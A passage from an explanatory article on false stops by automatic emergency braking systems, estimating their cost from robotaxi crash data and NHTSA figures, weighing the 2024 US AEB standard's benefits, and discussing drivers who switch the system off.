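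Regulators could use the same method for false stops. They would need to know how many shadows, bridges and oncoming trucks a car passes per kilometre, and how often it brakes for each. If a car passes ten sharp shadows per kilometre and brakes for one in a million, shadows will cause one false stop every 100,000 kilometres. Testers could check the braking rate by replaying millions of recorded shadows through the software. The method's main weakness is that it would leave out false stops whose causes have not yet been discovered.

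Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not count false stops as a danger. Their imaginary car drives on a single-lane road with no traffic behind it, and they remark that false positives might make the car useless "but never unsafe". On such a road, unlike a real road with other drivers, C_false is close to zero, so the car should brake at almost any sign of an obstacle.

### Putting a price on a false stop

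Cruise's cars contributed to about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events, which is a very rough estimate of the risk from a hard stop in city traffic. If the average crash cost $20,000 (an invented figure), each hard stop would cost about $26 in crashes. A mild slowdown would cost far less, since none of the nearly 26,000 reports about Teslas described a crash.

In NHTSA's analysis of low-speed contact, dividing $179.1 million by the 2,227 injuries and deaths gives about $80,000 per person hurt or killed, at speeds of no more than 10 km/h. That is roughly 3,000 times the cost of a false stop, which puts the threshold for braking at about 0.03 percent. At higher speeds, a collision would cost more and the threshold would be lower still. The ratio would be much smaller for touching a parked car at walking pace, so a car should brake on weaker evidence for a possible person than for a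 possible parked car.

The same estimate provides a check on NHTSA's claim that extra false stops are unlikely to cancel the standard's benefits. According to Boursorama, the agency put the net benefits at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the lives of the vehicles. Spread over 15 million new vehicles, about a year's sales in the United States, the lower figure is roughly $390 each. At $26 per stop, 15 extra false stops during a car's life, or one a year for 15 years, would cancel that benefit.

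NHTSA's claim is plausible if the standard adds one hard false stop per car every five or ten years, but fails if it adds one a month. The agency's assumption that the rate will not change is therefore important to its conclusion. The $26 figure comes from robotaxis driving in cities, though, and could be several times too high or too low for ordinary cars.

The benefits are uncertain too. NHTSA calculated its forecast of 360 lives saved and 24,000 injuries prevented each year based on the performance of the best car in each test scenario. On real roads, rain, dirty sensors and worn tyres will reduce the benefit. But the agency also left out some likely gains, such as fewer collisions with animals and road users other than pedestrians.

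The harm a false stop does also depends on the car behind. Infostart describes a car that braked to a standstill for no apparent reason as it approached a motorway tunnel in Europe. The driver behind was newly licensed, and that car's automatic braking prevented a collision. NHTSA expects AEB in following cars to prevent such collisions more often, because most new cars now have it. By the end of 2023, 20 carmakers had fitted it to at least 95 percent of their new US vehicles. But many older cars do not have it, and motorcyclists, who suffered several of the injuries behind Cruise and Zoox vehicles, cannot rely on it either.

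The 2024 standard does not apply to heavy trucks, which are a harder case. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reports that NHTSA has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023. The agency had 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle in the road, and some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Other truckers told regulators that the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend had set off their brakes. Like the Tesla complaints, these accounts do not show how often false braking happens per mile.

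### Drivers who switch the system off

False stops can also lead to deaths by persuading drivers to turn AEB off. VERN, a Dutch association of professional drivers and business owners, recommends switching it off temporarily in crowded or chaotic traffic and when other vehicles merge suddenly. According to Infostart, VERN accepts that AEB's reactions are often technically correct, but argues that an experienced driver would brake more gently. Drivers who follow VERN's recommendation lose AEB's protection in some of the situations where they are most likely to need it. The recommendation alone doesn't show how many drivers follow it.

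Suppose each false stop leads one driver in 20 to lose trust in AEB and switch it off for good. If the system is worth $390 over the life of the car, the average loss from each stop is up to $20. Adding this to the $26 estimate for crashes nearly doubles the cost of a false stop. Counting this loss raises the threshold for braking, so a car that brakes slightly less readily could save more people because more drivers would leave the system on.

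The US standard largely prevents drivers from turning AEB off. Carmakers may not fit an off switch for it, except in police vehicles. AEB may switch off when the driver selects a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or when another system would interfere with it, but it must normally come back on the next time the driver starts the car. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow an off switch, and the agency refused.

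The ban keeps AEB on for drivers who would otherwise turn it off after one bad experience. But if a car brakes for no reason at the same bridge every week, its owner has no way to prevent the false braking until the carmaker issues a fix. Many of the Tesla owners responded to false slowdowns by pressing the accelerator. A driver who has learned to do this may do it again when the car is braking for a person.
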